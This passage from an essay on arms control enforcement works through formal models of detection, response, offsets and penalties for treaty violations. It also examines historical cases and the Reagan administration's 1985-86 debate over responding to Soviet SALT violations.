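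| Chance of detection | Chance of response | Penalty needed if the offset is immediate | Penalty needed if B keeps a quarter of its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.23*G* | 0.48*G* |
| 80% | 80% | 0.56*G* | 0.81*G* |
| 80% | 50% | 1.5*G* | 1.75*G* |
| 50% | 50% | 3*G* | 3.25*G* |
| 80% | 20% | 5.25*G* | 5.5*G* |

Better detection can reduce the required penalty only to a limit set by A's chance of responding. If A were certain to find the missiles but responded only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed *G*. If A kept its 80% chance of detection and raised its chance of responding to 90%, the penalty would have to exceed only 0.39*G*.

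Britain had excellent evidence of a violation in 1936 but did not act on it. The Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* entered the British dockyard at Gibraltar after an accidental explosion, and careful measurement showed that she displaced at least 10% more than the 10,000 tons allowed by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Robin Ranger described the case in the Heritage Foundation proposal on the INF Treaty and quoted the Royal Navy's official historian on the British response. The Committee of Imperial Defence considered a protest but dropped the matter because it wanted better relations with Italy and hoped that Italy would join the new London Naval Treaty. Iklé later predicted this behaviour. If *q* is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter a violation, however good the evidence.

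A slow offset matters most when A is otherwise reliable. If B keeps a quarter of its gain, the required penalty rises by 0.25*G* in every row of the table. That doubles the penalty in the first row but makes little difference in the last one.

Deterrence depends on B's own estimate of each quantity. A penalty that A intends to impose will not deter B if B thinks A is bluffing. There are also few historical cases from which to estimate how often states respond. National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) uses the same 12 questions to compare four cases: German violations of the Versailles Treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. The formula can show whether a change in one quantity raises or lowers the required penalty, but nobody could use it to set a schedule of penalties for real violations.

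### When an offset alone deters

So far, cheating has cost B nothing unless A responds. But a secret weapons programme is usually expensive. B has to pay for the missiles, hide the factory, and perhaps do without the flight tests that would show whether the missiles work. Let *K* be this cost, which B bears whether or not A responds. An offset with no penalty at all then deters B if

*K* > (1 − *pq*)*G* + *pqaG*.

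With an 80% chance of detection, a 50% chance of response and an immediate offset, *K* must exceed 0.6*G*, or $6 billion in the example. If both chances are 90%, *K* must exceed $1.9 billion.

Iklé's objection to restorative measures is therefore strongest when cheating takes little investment. A state that loads spare warheads onto missiles it already owns risks very little if the worst outcome is that its rival does the same. A state that has to build and conceal a whole industry would lose its investment if the violation failed, leaving it worse off than if it had complied.

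The cost of cheating, *K*, also reduces the penalty, *F*, that A needs. B pays *K* every time it cheats but pays *F* only when A catches it and responds. If that happens 40% of the time, each dollar of *K* deters B as much as $2.50 of *F*. Inspections can therefore deter B both by making detection more likely and by forcing it to spend more on concealment.

### Losing the agreement as a penalty

A may not need to devise a penalty if B values the agreement itself. Suppose that the agreement is worth *b* to B each year, for example because both sides save money on missiles. Let *d* be B's yearly discount factor, so that *d* = 0.9 means that B values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit today. If A responds to a violation by ending the agreement for good, B loses *b* in every later year, and the total penalty is

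*F* = *db*/(1 − *d*).

If *b* is 0.2*G*, this comes to 1.8*G* when *d* is 0.9 and 0.8*G* when *d* is 0.8. The penalty needed was 1.5*G* with an 80% chance of detection and a 50% chance of response, so losing the agreement would deter the more patient government but not the less patient one. Deterrence requires a discount factor above about 0.88. A ruler who expects to lose power within a few years may discount the future much more heavily, even if the state would gain from the agreement for decades.

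Ending cooperation permanently is a severe threat, but a temporary suspension is a much weaker one. At *d* = 0.9, a five-year suspension reduces B's payoff by only about 0.74*G*. A would have to suspend cooperation for 18 years to bring the penalty above 1.5*G*. If governments could not keep up sanctions for long, as Iklé expected, they would have the same trouble with a long suspension.

Ending cooperation also deprives A of its own benefits, which weakens the threat. After a year or two, both governments would be better off with a new agreement, and if B expects them to negotiate one, B will expect to lose only a year or two of benefits. An agreement that is more useful to both sides gives B more to lose by breaking it, but it also makes it harder for A to refuse to revive the agreement.

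The loss of cooperation also limits where Iklé's coin-toss comparison applies. In his 1960 memorandum, restoration meant returning to the situation that would have existed without an agreement. A violator that had been gaining from the agreement would lose those benefits as well as its illicit advantage, leaving it worse off than if it had complied. The comparison best fits a state that gets little from the agreement or signed it in order to cheat.

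### Why arms control is rare

In the formal model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the main penalty for cheating is the loss of cooperation. State A monitors state B, which may arm. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or ends the bargaining with a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. B can accept the offer and still invest secretly in arms.

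Under an arms control deal, B promises not to arm, and A makes more generous offers in return. If A catches B cheating, they go back to behaving as they would without a deal. B then arms whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or weapons of its own. If A has to rely on its own intelligence, a deal is possible only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

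*δ* is the discount factor from one period to the next, *λ* is the chance that B's effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus, the total value the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict. *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed, *V* is what B gets without a deal, and *k* is the cost of one period's effort. The left side is the most A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is B's expected gain from one period of cheating, minus the cost.

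The simpler formula sets no limit on *F*. Coe and Vaynman's penalty cannot exceed *S*, because A would prefer no deal to offering B more than that for complying. But even a small surplus can deter B from arming for a large gain, because arming takes time. Suppose that each period is a month, *δ* is 0.99, and B's gain from arming is 20 times the surplus. Suppose also that each month of effort lowers B's payoff by a twentieth of the surplus and has a 2% chance of success. The deal then holds if A has at least a 34% chance of detecting the effort each month, since B would have only about a 6% chance of finishing before A caught it. If B could arm twice as fast, with a 4% chance of success each month, A would need a 74% chance of detection.

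Coe and Vaynman predict from this result that states should find it easier to limit warships than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and do not look like civilian equipment. They also predict that an agreement allowing a technically advanced state 100 nuclear weapons should need less monitoring than one allowing it none, because a few hidden weapons change the balance more when the limit is zero.

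Coe and Vaynman then ask why states do not accept enough inspections to make cheating hopeless. In their model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. But inspectors also see things that would help A in a war, such as the layout of a base or the weakness of a garrison. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather use the information to attack or outbuild B. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states cannot reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in American dealings with Iraq, in great-power negotiations between the world wars and in Cold War talks. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

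Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was because governments could check naval limits through espionage alone. Ranger's cases suggest that espionage was less reliable than that, since spies could count battleships but could not easily determine their weight. Germany's *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* each exceeded the weight limit by about 20%. Some analysts in British naval intelligence doubted the German figures, but their director accepted them, and the head of the German navy denied any violation.

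The model also can't show whether A should match B's weapons or impose a heavier penalty, which is the choice at issue in this debate, because Coe and Vaynman treat sanctions, invasion and counter-arming as equivalent. All three are costly and preserve A's power relative to B's, so the model can show only when the prospect of a response will deter B. Coe and Vaynman also assume that detection leads to a response, whereas Iklé thought the response was the step most likely to fail.

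### False accusations

Coe and Vaynman assume that A may miss a violation but never detects one that did not happen, so in their model a heavy penalty does not harm a state that complies. Real intelligence services make both kinds of mistake, and false alarms weaken deterrence because B may suffer the penalty even if it complies.

Let *f* be the chance that A punishes B although B has complied. The penalty then has to satisfy

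*F* > (1 − *pq* + *pqa*)*G*/(*pq* − *f*).

With *pq* = 0.4 and an immediate offset, a 10% chance of a false penalty raises the required *F* from 1.5*G* to 2*G*, and a 30% chance raises it to 6*G*. If the chance of a false penalty, *f*, reaches *pq*, no penalty can deter B, because B is as likely to suffer it when it complies as when it cheats. False penalties also give honest states less reason to join. If B faced a 10% risk each year of a mistaken penalty of 2*G*, its expected loss would be 0.2*G* a year, which would cancel the whole benefit of the agreement in the earlier example.

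Iraq shows how such a mistake can happen. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that the programmes continued, but they based this almost entirely on presumption, since Iraq had hidden its work so well before. Iraq had obstructed inspectors and concealed weapons for years, but when the United States invaded the next year, Iraq suffered the heaviest possible penalty for programmes it no longer had.

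False accusations are more likely under some agreements than others. Roberts notes that the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive work but forbids offensive work, and that the line between them is unclear. He also mentions the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the United States bombed after the attacks on its embassies in Africa. The Clinton administration apparently never persuaded its critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work.

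An offset does less damage than a penalty if the accusation turns out to be false. A can scrap missiles it built against a threat that did not exist, though it will have wasted money and may have alarmed B. It cannot easily give back what a punished state lost. This is a reason to start an offset on weaker evidence and withhold the penalty until the evidence is strong. But a higher standard of proof lowers *q*, so the penalty has to be larger.

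### Costly penalties and doubtful threats

Almost every penalty also harms the country that imposes it. If A builds 60 missiles in reply to B's 20, its taxpayers pay for all of them, and if it closes its market to B, its importers lose their suppliers there. The penalty cannot undo B's violation, so A has to believe that it will prevent enough later violations to outweigh this harm. If a penalty harms A half as much as another violation would, it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of that violation by more than 50 percentage points.

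States that the violation does not threaten are even harder to persuade. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, while East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq. An embargo needs many participants, and most of them would be sacrificing to protect someone else.

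Governments may try to make up for a weak will to punish by threatening a larger penalty. This can backfire because larger penalties usually hurt the punisher more, so rivals may doubt the threat. Suppose that A doubles its threatened penalty from 1.5*G* to 3*G*, where *G* is B's gain from cheating, and B's estimate of the chance that A will respond falls from 50% to 25%. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected penalty stays at 0.6*G*. But if A offsets B's gain only when it also punishes, B now expects to keep the gain 80% of the time instead of 60%. Its expected profit from cheating rises from zero to 0.2*G*.

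A can avoid part of this problem by separating the offset from the penalty. The offset is easier to justify at home and with allies, so A may be able to make it nearly automatic even if the penalty remains in doubt. If A offsets 90% of the violations it detects but punishes only half of them, the penalty needed falls by more than half, from 1.5*G* to 0.7*G*.

### The Heritage proposal for the INF Treaty

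A government can also make a response more likely by committing to it in advance. Ranger proposed such a commitment in December 1987, the month Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. He quoted Iklé's statement that a violator must fear losing more than it gains, and argued that the Soviet Union would have no incentive to comply with a treaty that lacked penalties. If the administration would not provide penalties, he wrote, the Senate should do so when it approved the treaty.

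Others in Washington had raised the same question. Clark (1983) recommended to Reagan an article by Senator Malcolm Wallop on Soviet noncompliance. Clark's White House memorandum, *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, had "So What?" in its subject line. Ranger quoted a later book by Wallop and Angelo Codevilla, which accused presidents of being no more willing to enforce a new agreement than the old ones.

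Ranger's scheme, which he called a "Positive Compliance Regime", had five parts. First, the United States would state in advance how it understood the treaty and what it would treat as a violation. It might announce, for example, that any test of a successor to the SS-20 missile would halt American reductions. Second, Congress would fund the weapons needed for a response, such as defences against medium-range missiles and non-nuclear cruise missiles. Third, the United States would carry out each stage of its reductions only if the president and the Senate found that the Soviets were complying. Fourth, a new Senate committee would monitor both Soviet compliance and American readiness to respond. Fifth, the government would settle suspected violations in public debate, as far as secrecy allowed, rather than in confidential talks with the Soviets.

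Ranger cited a precedent for preparing a response by law. In the 1930s, Congress authorised new battleships on condition that the president found another treaty power had begun building replacements for its own. Roosevelt made that finding, and the United States built two. Congress had therefore decided in advance whether to respond, which is the best way to raise *q*.

Most of Ranger's scheme was not punitive, despite its language of penalties. He wanted a proportional response that would "either induce Soviet compliance or offset any Soviet gains". A halt in American reductions would be corrective if it ended when the Soviets complied, and missile defences are an offset, so neither met the standard that Ranger took from Iklé. His proposed response to the Krasnoyarsk radar came closer. He wanted the United States to threaten to end the ABM Treaty unless the Soviets dismantled their illegal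 radars within a year. He also wanted it to reopen its missile defence site in North Dakota with 100 interceptors, at a cost of less than $4 billion over ten years. But the treaty already allowed one such site, and an ultimatum is mainly a means of correction.

The third part of the scheme would also have made a mistaken response more likely. Two-thirds of the Senate had to agree with the president's certification that the Soviets were complying, so 34 senators could have stopped the American reductions even if there had been no violation. Some might have done so because they disliked the treaty. The penalty would also have hurt the United States, because the Soviets were due to give up more than three times as many warheads as the Americans and would probably have stopped their own reductions in response. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 without adopting the scheme. If the scheme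 had been in force, a dispute over two missiles left at the wrong base might have delayed the destruction of more than a thousand others.

### Leaving instead of cheating

A penalty for breaking a treaty does not apply to a state that leaves it lawfully. Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, usually three or six months in advance. Japan used this right before it built *Yamato*, so even a severe penalty in the earlier naval treaties would not have applied to the ship.

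If B leaves, A knows at once and can start on an offset. B keeps only the share *a* of its gain, which it gets before A catches up, and it loses the benefits of the agreement. B is better off withdrawing if *aG* is larger than *db*/(1 − *d*). If the agreement is worth 0.05*G* a year to B and *d* is 0.9, B would lose 0.45*G* by leaving, so it will leave if it expects to keep more than 45% of its gain. A larger penalty for cheating does not affect this calculation, and its only effect may be that B withdraws when it would otherwise have cheated in secret.

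A would usually prefer open withdrawal to secret cheating because withdrawal gives it a warning. B has a similar choice in Coe and Vaynman's model, where it can shut out inspectors before it starts to arm. A then responds immediately, but it can no longer strike while its inspectors are giving it an advantage. North Korea took a comparable step in 1993, when it answered demands for special inspections by announcing that it would leave the NPT.

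A treaty can make withdrawal less attractive if its members also put non-members at a disadvantage. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, may not sell non-members certain chemicals that have both industrial and military uses. A state that leaves can no longer buy these chemicals from members, even if it has never broken the treaty. Without a disadvantage of this kind, heavier penalties for members may discourage states from joining, especially those that expect to be falsely accused.

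## What the Reagan administration wanted its responses to achieve

In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration spent almost a year deciding how to respond to Soviet violations that it had already reported to Congress. Fred Iklé, by then under secretary of defense for policy, took part in the debate. Declassified minutes and memoranda show that officials largely agreed about the violations but disagreed about what a response should achieve. Some wanted to offset Soviet gains, others wanted to bring the Soviet Union back into compliance or punish it, and several were thinking mainly of Congress and the allies.

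The United States was launching Trident submarines, which carried 24 missiles each. As they went to sea, it had to dismantle older Poseidon submarines, which carried 16 each, to stay within the ceilings of SALT II and of SALT I, the 1972 agreement that had frozen the number of missile launchers. With each new Trident, Reagan therefore had to decide whether to keep dismantling submarines to observe agreements that he believed the Soviet Union was breaking.

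### Three purposes in one directive

At the start of 1985, the policy was still mostly diplomatic. Under a February directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), the government would press the Soviet Union to correct its violations and take those violations into account when planning American forces. On 3 June, with the seventh Trident submarine due to go to sea that summer, Reagan's advisers met to discuss whether to go further.

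The minutes of a National Security Council meeting record several aims. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that keeping or removing the older weapons would make little difference to the outcome of a war if the planned new missiles arrived. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to send a "definite but moderate signal" and hoped to use the violations to win support for those missiles. William Casey, the director of central intelligence, wanted the Soviets to know that violations would hurt them politically. Attorney General Edwin Meese thought the issue was how to get into the best propaganda position. Reagan wrote in his diary that day that he did not have the answer yet.

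A week later Reagan issued *National Security Decision Directive 173* (NSDD-173), under which the United States would deny the Soviet Union the military benefit of violations it could no longer correct. For violations it could still correct, the United States would prepare responses that gave Moscow an incentive to do so and served as a hedge in case it did not. Reagan also wanted Moscow to understand that violations "entail real costs". The directive therefore combined offsetting, corrective and punitive purposes.

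Separating violations this way makes sense because pressure cannot make a government undo something that cannot be undone. But Reagan's main example was doubtful. He called the SS-25, the second new Soviet intercontinental missile, an irreversible violation because the Soviets had already tested and deployed it. They could not unlearn what the tests had taught them, but they could have scrapped the missiles, as they later scrapped the SS-20s. Reagan instead pointed to Midgetman, a small American missile then in development, as a possible response. It might eventually have matched the SS-25, but its flight tests were not due to begin until 1988.

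The "real costs" are hard to find in the instructions that followed. Reagan told the Defense Department to design proportionate responses to specific violations that the Soviets failed to correct. A government that stopped cheating when the United States objected would therefore have faced no response, while one that persisted would have lost roughly what it had gained. Apart from the money spent on cheating, neither would have been worse off than if it had complied, so the policy did not meet Iklé's condition for deterrence.

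Reagan added that American responses need not match the violations in kind and that "tit-for-tat responses are less useful". This is sound advice when the aim is to offset a violation. The United States would have gained nothing from building an illegal radar of its own, whereas decoys that could confuse Soviet interceptors would have reduced the value of the radar at Krasnoyarsk. But a response in kind is easier to recognise as a response. If the United States answers a radar with a cruise missile, it has to explain to Moscow, its allies and Congress how the two are connected.

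The immediate result was mild. Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle the Poseidon submarine *Sam Rayburn* and gave the Soviets more time. An American official complained that the policy meant getting tough "next time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT*. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had suggested a "proportionate response". He had also proposed mothballing the submarine and speeding up Midgetman at once, but Reagan did neither.

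### Weinberger's package

The directive gave the Defense Department until mid-November to propose responses. Officials called the exercise RSVP, short for "Responding to Soviet Violations Policy", according to the State Department's *Abbreviations and Terms*. The State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* notes that the New York Times printed the full text of Weinberger's letter on the first part of the study on 16 November. Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva three days later. The specific proposals followed in December.

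*Letter From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to President Reagan* lists five criteria for choosing among the nearly 30 options the Defense Department had reviewed. A response had to be militarily significant enough to leave the Soviet Union worse off than if it had complied, which is close to Iklé's standard for a penalty. It also had to be reversible if the Soviets returned to compliance, as a corrective measure should be. It had to be affordable and to show that the United States would not accept a double standard. Finally, it had to look like a response to the violations rather than an attempt to recover money that Congress had cut from the defence budget.

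Weinberger recommended four measures that would together cost about half a billion dollars, and wanted Congress to fund them through a separate Arms Control Compliance Act. The most expensive, at $334 million to $400 million, was to keep two Poseidon submarines that the SALT limits would have required the navy to dismantle in 1986. The navy would remove their fuel and decide later whether to overhaul, convert or scrap them. Weinberger thought they might one day carry part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on missile defence, and that this prospect would give the United States leverage over Moscow.

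The air force could also spend $33 million to take 50 Minuteman III missiles out of storage and put them in silos that held the older Minuteman II. Each Minuteman III carried three warheads and each Minuteman II carried one, so the United States would gain 100 warheads. The third measure was to encrypt the data from American missile tests, since the Soviets were encrypting almost all of theirs. The fourth was to spend $120 million on research into defences against Soviet chemical and biological weapons.

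The encryption and the research were each clearly connected to a particular violation, but they worked very differently. Better protective equipment would make Soviet chemical and biological weapons less useful without breaking any treaty. American encryption would keep information from the Soviets but would not give the United States any of the Soviet data it was missing, so it was a tit-for-tat measure of the kind Reagan had discouraged.

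Critics outside the government were divided. In *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Holmes (1985) called for "compensatory" actions, including more Minuteman III missiles and bombers, and argued that unconditional American compliance would give Moscow no incentive to comply. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association thought that any American retaliation would be militarily insignificant, but that a Soviet reply might be significant. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets could add multiple-warhead missiles much faster than the United States could (*Retaliation for Soviet SALT II Breaches Urged*, 1986).

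### The Joint Chiefs' objection

The Joint Chiefs had already given Weinberger different advice. On 26 November, Admiral William Crowe, Vessey's successor, wrote to him in *Response to Soviet Violation Policy* (Crowe, 1985) that the government had designed its existing programme of new missiles, submarines and bombers, together with SDI, to allow for past and foreseeable Soviet violations. The programme would be a proper and effective response if Congress funded it in full. Crowe acknowledged "the temptation to express US anger in a dramatic fashion", but the Chiefs opposed any additional measure that took money from the programme, even one with some military value.

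If the Chiefs were right, the United States already had a hedge and only needed to finish funding it. This was a good argument against buying more weapons. But the programme could neither punish the Soviet Union nor correct its behaviour, because Reagan meant to build the new forces whether or not Moscow stopped its violations.

The Chiefs also had their own reasons to object. They believed an early draft of Weinberger's study implied they had been slow to respond to the Soviet threat, according to the Los Angeles Times. They also thought encryption was a waste of money, because the Soviets could learn most of what they needed from the American technical press. Under the new Gramm-Rudman deficit-reduction law, any special response would probably compete for money with the forces the Chiefs wanted most.

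### The meeting of 25 March 1986

By March, Iklé was worried. In *Response to Soviet Violations*, Iklé (1986) told Weinberger that officials agreed Reagan had to do "something", but that this might end in "an insignificant compromise". Many of the proposed measures no longer looked like good value to him. He preferred to free SDI from a restrictive reading of the ABM Treaty, which the administration followed in practice even though it considered a broader reading legally correct. If he had to choose, he would rather free SDI and keep observing the SALT limits than pay to keep "a few old" submarines.

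Iklé chose the measure he thought would most help American security, which was not necessarily the best penalty. The administration claimed that the treaty already allowed the broader reading, so it could have adopted that reading even if the Soviets had never cheated. Iklé reported that some colleagues therefore considered it a weak response, and that others feared it would make a lawful act look like an American violation.

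Reagan's advisers took up the options on 25 March. The eighth Trident, *Nevada*, was due to begin sea trials in May. The State Department and the arms control agency had added four proposals to Weinberger's list: a renewed commitment to Midgetman, decoys and manoeuvring warheads that could get past Soviet defences, cruise missile launchers for attack submarines, and faster production of a stealthy air-launched cruise missile. National security adviser John Poindexter had warned Reagan about the drawbacks in *Tuesday's NSPG on the U.S. Response to Soviet Violations of Arms Control*, estimating that each Poseidon would need a 27-month overhaul costing $167 million and might then serve for only three more years. The first attack submarine would not receive its new launchers until 1989.

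John Whitehead, who represented the State Department, opposed breaking the numerical limits. According to the minutes of the National Security Planning Group, a small committee of the president's senior advisers, he saw no benefit in sending two old submarines back to sea and did not think 100 more warheads would matter much in a force of 7,000. He thought breaking the limits would damage the Geneva negotiations, relations with allies and support in Congress for the defence budget. He also feared that the Soviets would use an American breach as an excuse to observe no limits at all.

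Weinberger objected to the State Department's measures partly because they were expensive and partly because they complied with the treaties. The decoys, for instance, were a direct offset to a possible Soviet missile defence, but the Defense Department did not think the threat justified the money. Weinberger wanted the Poseidons as a visible demonstration that SALT no longer bound the United States, so a measure that improved American forces without breaking the limit would not have satisfied him.

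Treasury Secretary James Baker said that most of the options were merely symbolic and asked why the United States needed symbolism now. Poindexter answered that the next Trident was going to sea in May. That deadline depended on an American shipyard's schedule, not on the progress of the SS-25 or the Krasnoyarsk radar.

A symbolic response can still affect deterrence if it persuades the other side that later violations will meet a stronger one. But it can also show how little the injured state is prepared to do. In the CIA's *DCI Talking Points* (1986), which he prepared for a second meeting on 16 April, Casey warned against letting Soviet leaders see the United States make a major issue of the violations and then react weakly. Adelman had made a similar point in March, when he said that American credibility was at stake.

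The officials also disagreed about how far the Soviets had exceeded the limits on numbers. Holmes said they were at least 250 above SALT II's lower ceiling of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers. In the March meeting, Adelman put the excess at about two Poseidons' worth, or 32 launchers. He was probably measuring from the roughly 2,500 the Soviets had when they signed the treaty. Whitehead said they had shown restraint in their numbers. By Adelman's figure, keeping two Poseidons would have matched the Soviet excess almost exactly on paper, but the American launchers would have sat empty at a dock.

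Reagan doubted the value of the Poseidons. He asked why the United States should use something "on its last legs" and worried that doing so might harm American interests. He preferred the Minuteman exchange because the public could understand that good missiles should not stay in storage. Crowe agreed that it offered the best military return for the money. Casey opposed using encryption because the United States was trying to persuade the Soviets to stop using it.

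### The decision of May 1986

Reagan faced strong pressure from both sides before he decided. According to Wright, Linhard and Kraemer in *Wednesday's NSPG Talking Points on RSVP*, 53 senators had asked him to keep observing the limits through 1986, while 34 others favoured a response to the violations. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher had also urged restraint. The State Department proposed dismantling both Poseidons, while Weinberger wanted to keep them. Adelman's agency suggested scrapping one Poseidon and five old Titan missiles, which would have kept the United States within SALT I but not SALT II.

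On 21 April Reagan chose to scrap both submarines but warn that American restraint might soon end. Late in the year the air force would equip its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. That would take the United States over a combined SALT II limit of 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and cruise missile bombers, unless it dismantled something else. Reagan argued in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Consultation on U.S. Interim Restraint Policy* (1986) that this warning gave the Soviets strong military and political incentives to change course.

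The warning was seriously flawed as a corrective measure. In *President's Tentative Decision on Interim Restraint*, Gregg and Watson told Vice President George Bush that the Soviets would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to return to compliance by November, which made exceeding the limit a foregone conclusion. Reagan had already called the SS-25 violation irreversible. He was also asking the Soviets to reverse their military build-up and negotiate seriously in Geneva, so they might have corrected every violation and still not met his conditions.

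Reagan finalized the decision in May with *National Security Decision Directive 227* (NSDD-227). The United States would scrap the two submarines and from then on plan its forces according to the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. It would deploy the 131st bomber without dismantling another weapon to compensate. Reagan also ordered faster production of the stealthy cruise missile, but did not increase the total number, and asked for a study of future land-based missiles, including Midgetman.

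| Measure | What it would offset | What it would cost the Soviet Union | Could the United States reverse it? | Did Reagan adopt it in May 1986? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two Poseidon submarines | At most, a small excess in Soviet launchers | Little, since the submarines could not sail without long overhauls | Yes, by scrapping them later | No |
| Exchange 50 Minuteman II for Minuteman III | Part of the Soviet build-up, by adding 100 warheads | Little, as the American force already had about 7,000 | Yes, by exchanging them back | No |
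| Encrypt missile test data | Nothing directly, since it would reveal no Soviet data | Some knowledge of new American missiles | Yes for later tests | In part: he limited the release of sensitive data and kept encryption as an option |
| Research chemical and biological defences | Soviet chemical and biological weapons | Some of the military value of those weapons | Funding yes, knowledge no | No, his advisers moved it to the ordinary budget |
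| Develop Midgetman | The SS-25, several years late | A new mobile force that would be hard to attack | Yes, before deployment | Not yet: he ordered a study |
| Equip the 131st bomber without dismantling another weapon | No particular violation | More cruise missiles to defend against | Yes, by dismantling another weapon | Yes, for late 1986 |
| Speed up the stealthy cruise missile | No particular violation | Probably better air defences | Only in part, once the missiles existed | Yes |
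| Stop using SALT II as a standard | Nothing by itself | Less certainty about future American forces | Yes, by a change of policy | Yes |

The measures that were easiest to reverse would have hurt the Soviets least. The two measures on Weinberger's list that broke numerical limits were easy to undo because they relied on old weapons, which did not threaten the Soviets much. Edward Rowny, an arms control adviser, said that the stealthy cruise missile worried them more. But once the United States had built such a missile, it was unlikely to scrap it just because Moscow had stopped encrypting its test data.

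Reagan also promised that the United States would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. This ruled out building a larger force as a penalty. The restrictions on test data could not have served as a public penalty either, because he ordered officials not to comment on them publicly or discuss them with foreign governments. The restrictions might still have kept useful information from Soviet planners.

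By the time the bomber was ready, few officials were treating it as a response to Soviet violations. Crowe told the National Security Planning Group on 25 November that the navy and air force had made their plans without considering SALT. When he called the measures proportionate and appropriate, budget director James Miller asked whether they really were appropriate responses. Shultz said that the government should press ahead with its military plans and avoid comparisons with SALT. Three days later, the United States exceeded the SALT II limit with a bomber that it would have converted even if the Soviets had broken no treaty. Only the decision not to dismantle another weapon in compensation was connected to Soviet violations.

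### Wallop's argument about military posture

Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, had argued three years earlier that the debate should be about the state of American forces after two decades of arms control, not about the violations. In the article that Clark recommended to Reagan, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), Wallop complained that American politicians were arguing about treaty language while the military balance shifted against the United States.

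One of Wallop's examples was a dispute between two fellow senators about the missile later known as the SS-25. Under SALT II, differences in size and weight did not count as proof of a new type until after the twelfth flight test. The Soviets had made only three tests, so Joseph Biden could deny that there was a violation. James McClure could answer that the missile was obviously new. Wallop thought McClure had the stronger argument but that neither senator had addressed the main problem. By his count, the Soviets had recently produced four new missiles and begun work on another generation, while the United States had produced one and was planning two more.

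Wallop also argued that some of the most dangerous Soviet actions had not broken the treaties. In the 1970s the Soviets replaced most of their single-warhead SS-11 missiles with the SS-17 and SS-19, which carried several warheads each. According to Wallop, this stretched SALT I's definition of a "light" missile without directly violating it, but helped create the threat to American missiles that the negotiators had hoped to prevent. Perfect Soviet compliance would therefore not have removed that threat.

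If Wallop was right that most of the Soviet advantage was legal, an offset sized to the violations would have been far too small, and correcting the violations would also have achieved little. Reagan moved close to Wallop's position in May 1986, when he decided to plan American forces according to the Soviet threat and not the SALT limits. The Joint Chiefs had reached a similar conclusion because they were confident in the existing programme.

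But a policy based only on the overall threat gives a rival no particular reason to comply. If the United States builds whatever forces it needs and treats legal and illegal Soviet missiles alike, the Soviets face no extra penalty for violating a treaty. Wallop could accept this because he expected so little from treaties, but Whitehead could not, because he thought the limits were useful, "feeble as they were", and that the threat might grow without them.

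Wallop was more persuasive about why governments avoid responding. Drawing on Iklé's 1961 article, he wrote that a leader who announces a violation must then propose an expensive new policy, and that "this is not a good time" to accuse the other side if talks are under way. The Reagan administration announced the violations but ran into both problems when it tried to respond. Congress had cut the defence budget, and when Iklé proposed to free SDI, he got the impression that Poindexter thought the time was wrong because the administration was still testing Gorbachev's position on arms control.

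### Weinberger's forecast

The case for exceeding the limits depended partly on what the Soviets would do next. Weinberger told Reagan in December 1985 that a surge in Soviet forces was unlikely, because the Soviets could already destroy the American targets they cared about and thousands more warheads would cost them a great deal for little gain. He did expect them to keep some old launchers that they would otherwise have scrapped. But the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, estimated that without limits the Soviets could add 4,000 more warheads than the United States by 1990.

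The surge in Soviet warheads did not happen. In December 1986, after the United States had exceeded the SALT II limit, the Soviet government said it would keep to the treaty's ceilings for the time being. Reagan had said in May 1986 that the Soviets had more than 9,000 ballistic missile warheads. When the two countries exchanged data for the START treaty, the Soviets declared 9,416 as of September 1990, along with 2,500 deployed missiles and bombers. Under START's counting rules, the Soviet Union had 10,271 strategic warheads of all types and the United States had 10,563. The figures for 1986 and 1990 are only roughly comparable, but an increase of several thousand would have been obvious.

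Weinberger was therefore right about the outcome, although conditions were fairly favorable to his forecast. The United States exceeded SALT II by a small margin and promised not to build a larger force than the Soviet one. Gorbachev faced a weak economy and was negotiating deep cuts in nuclear weapons. A larger American breach or a different Soviet leader might have led to a different result.

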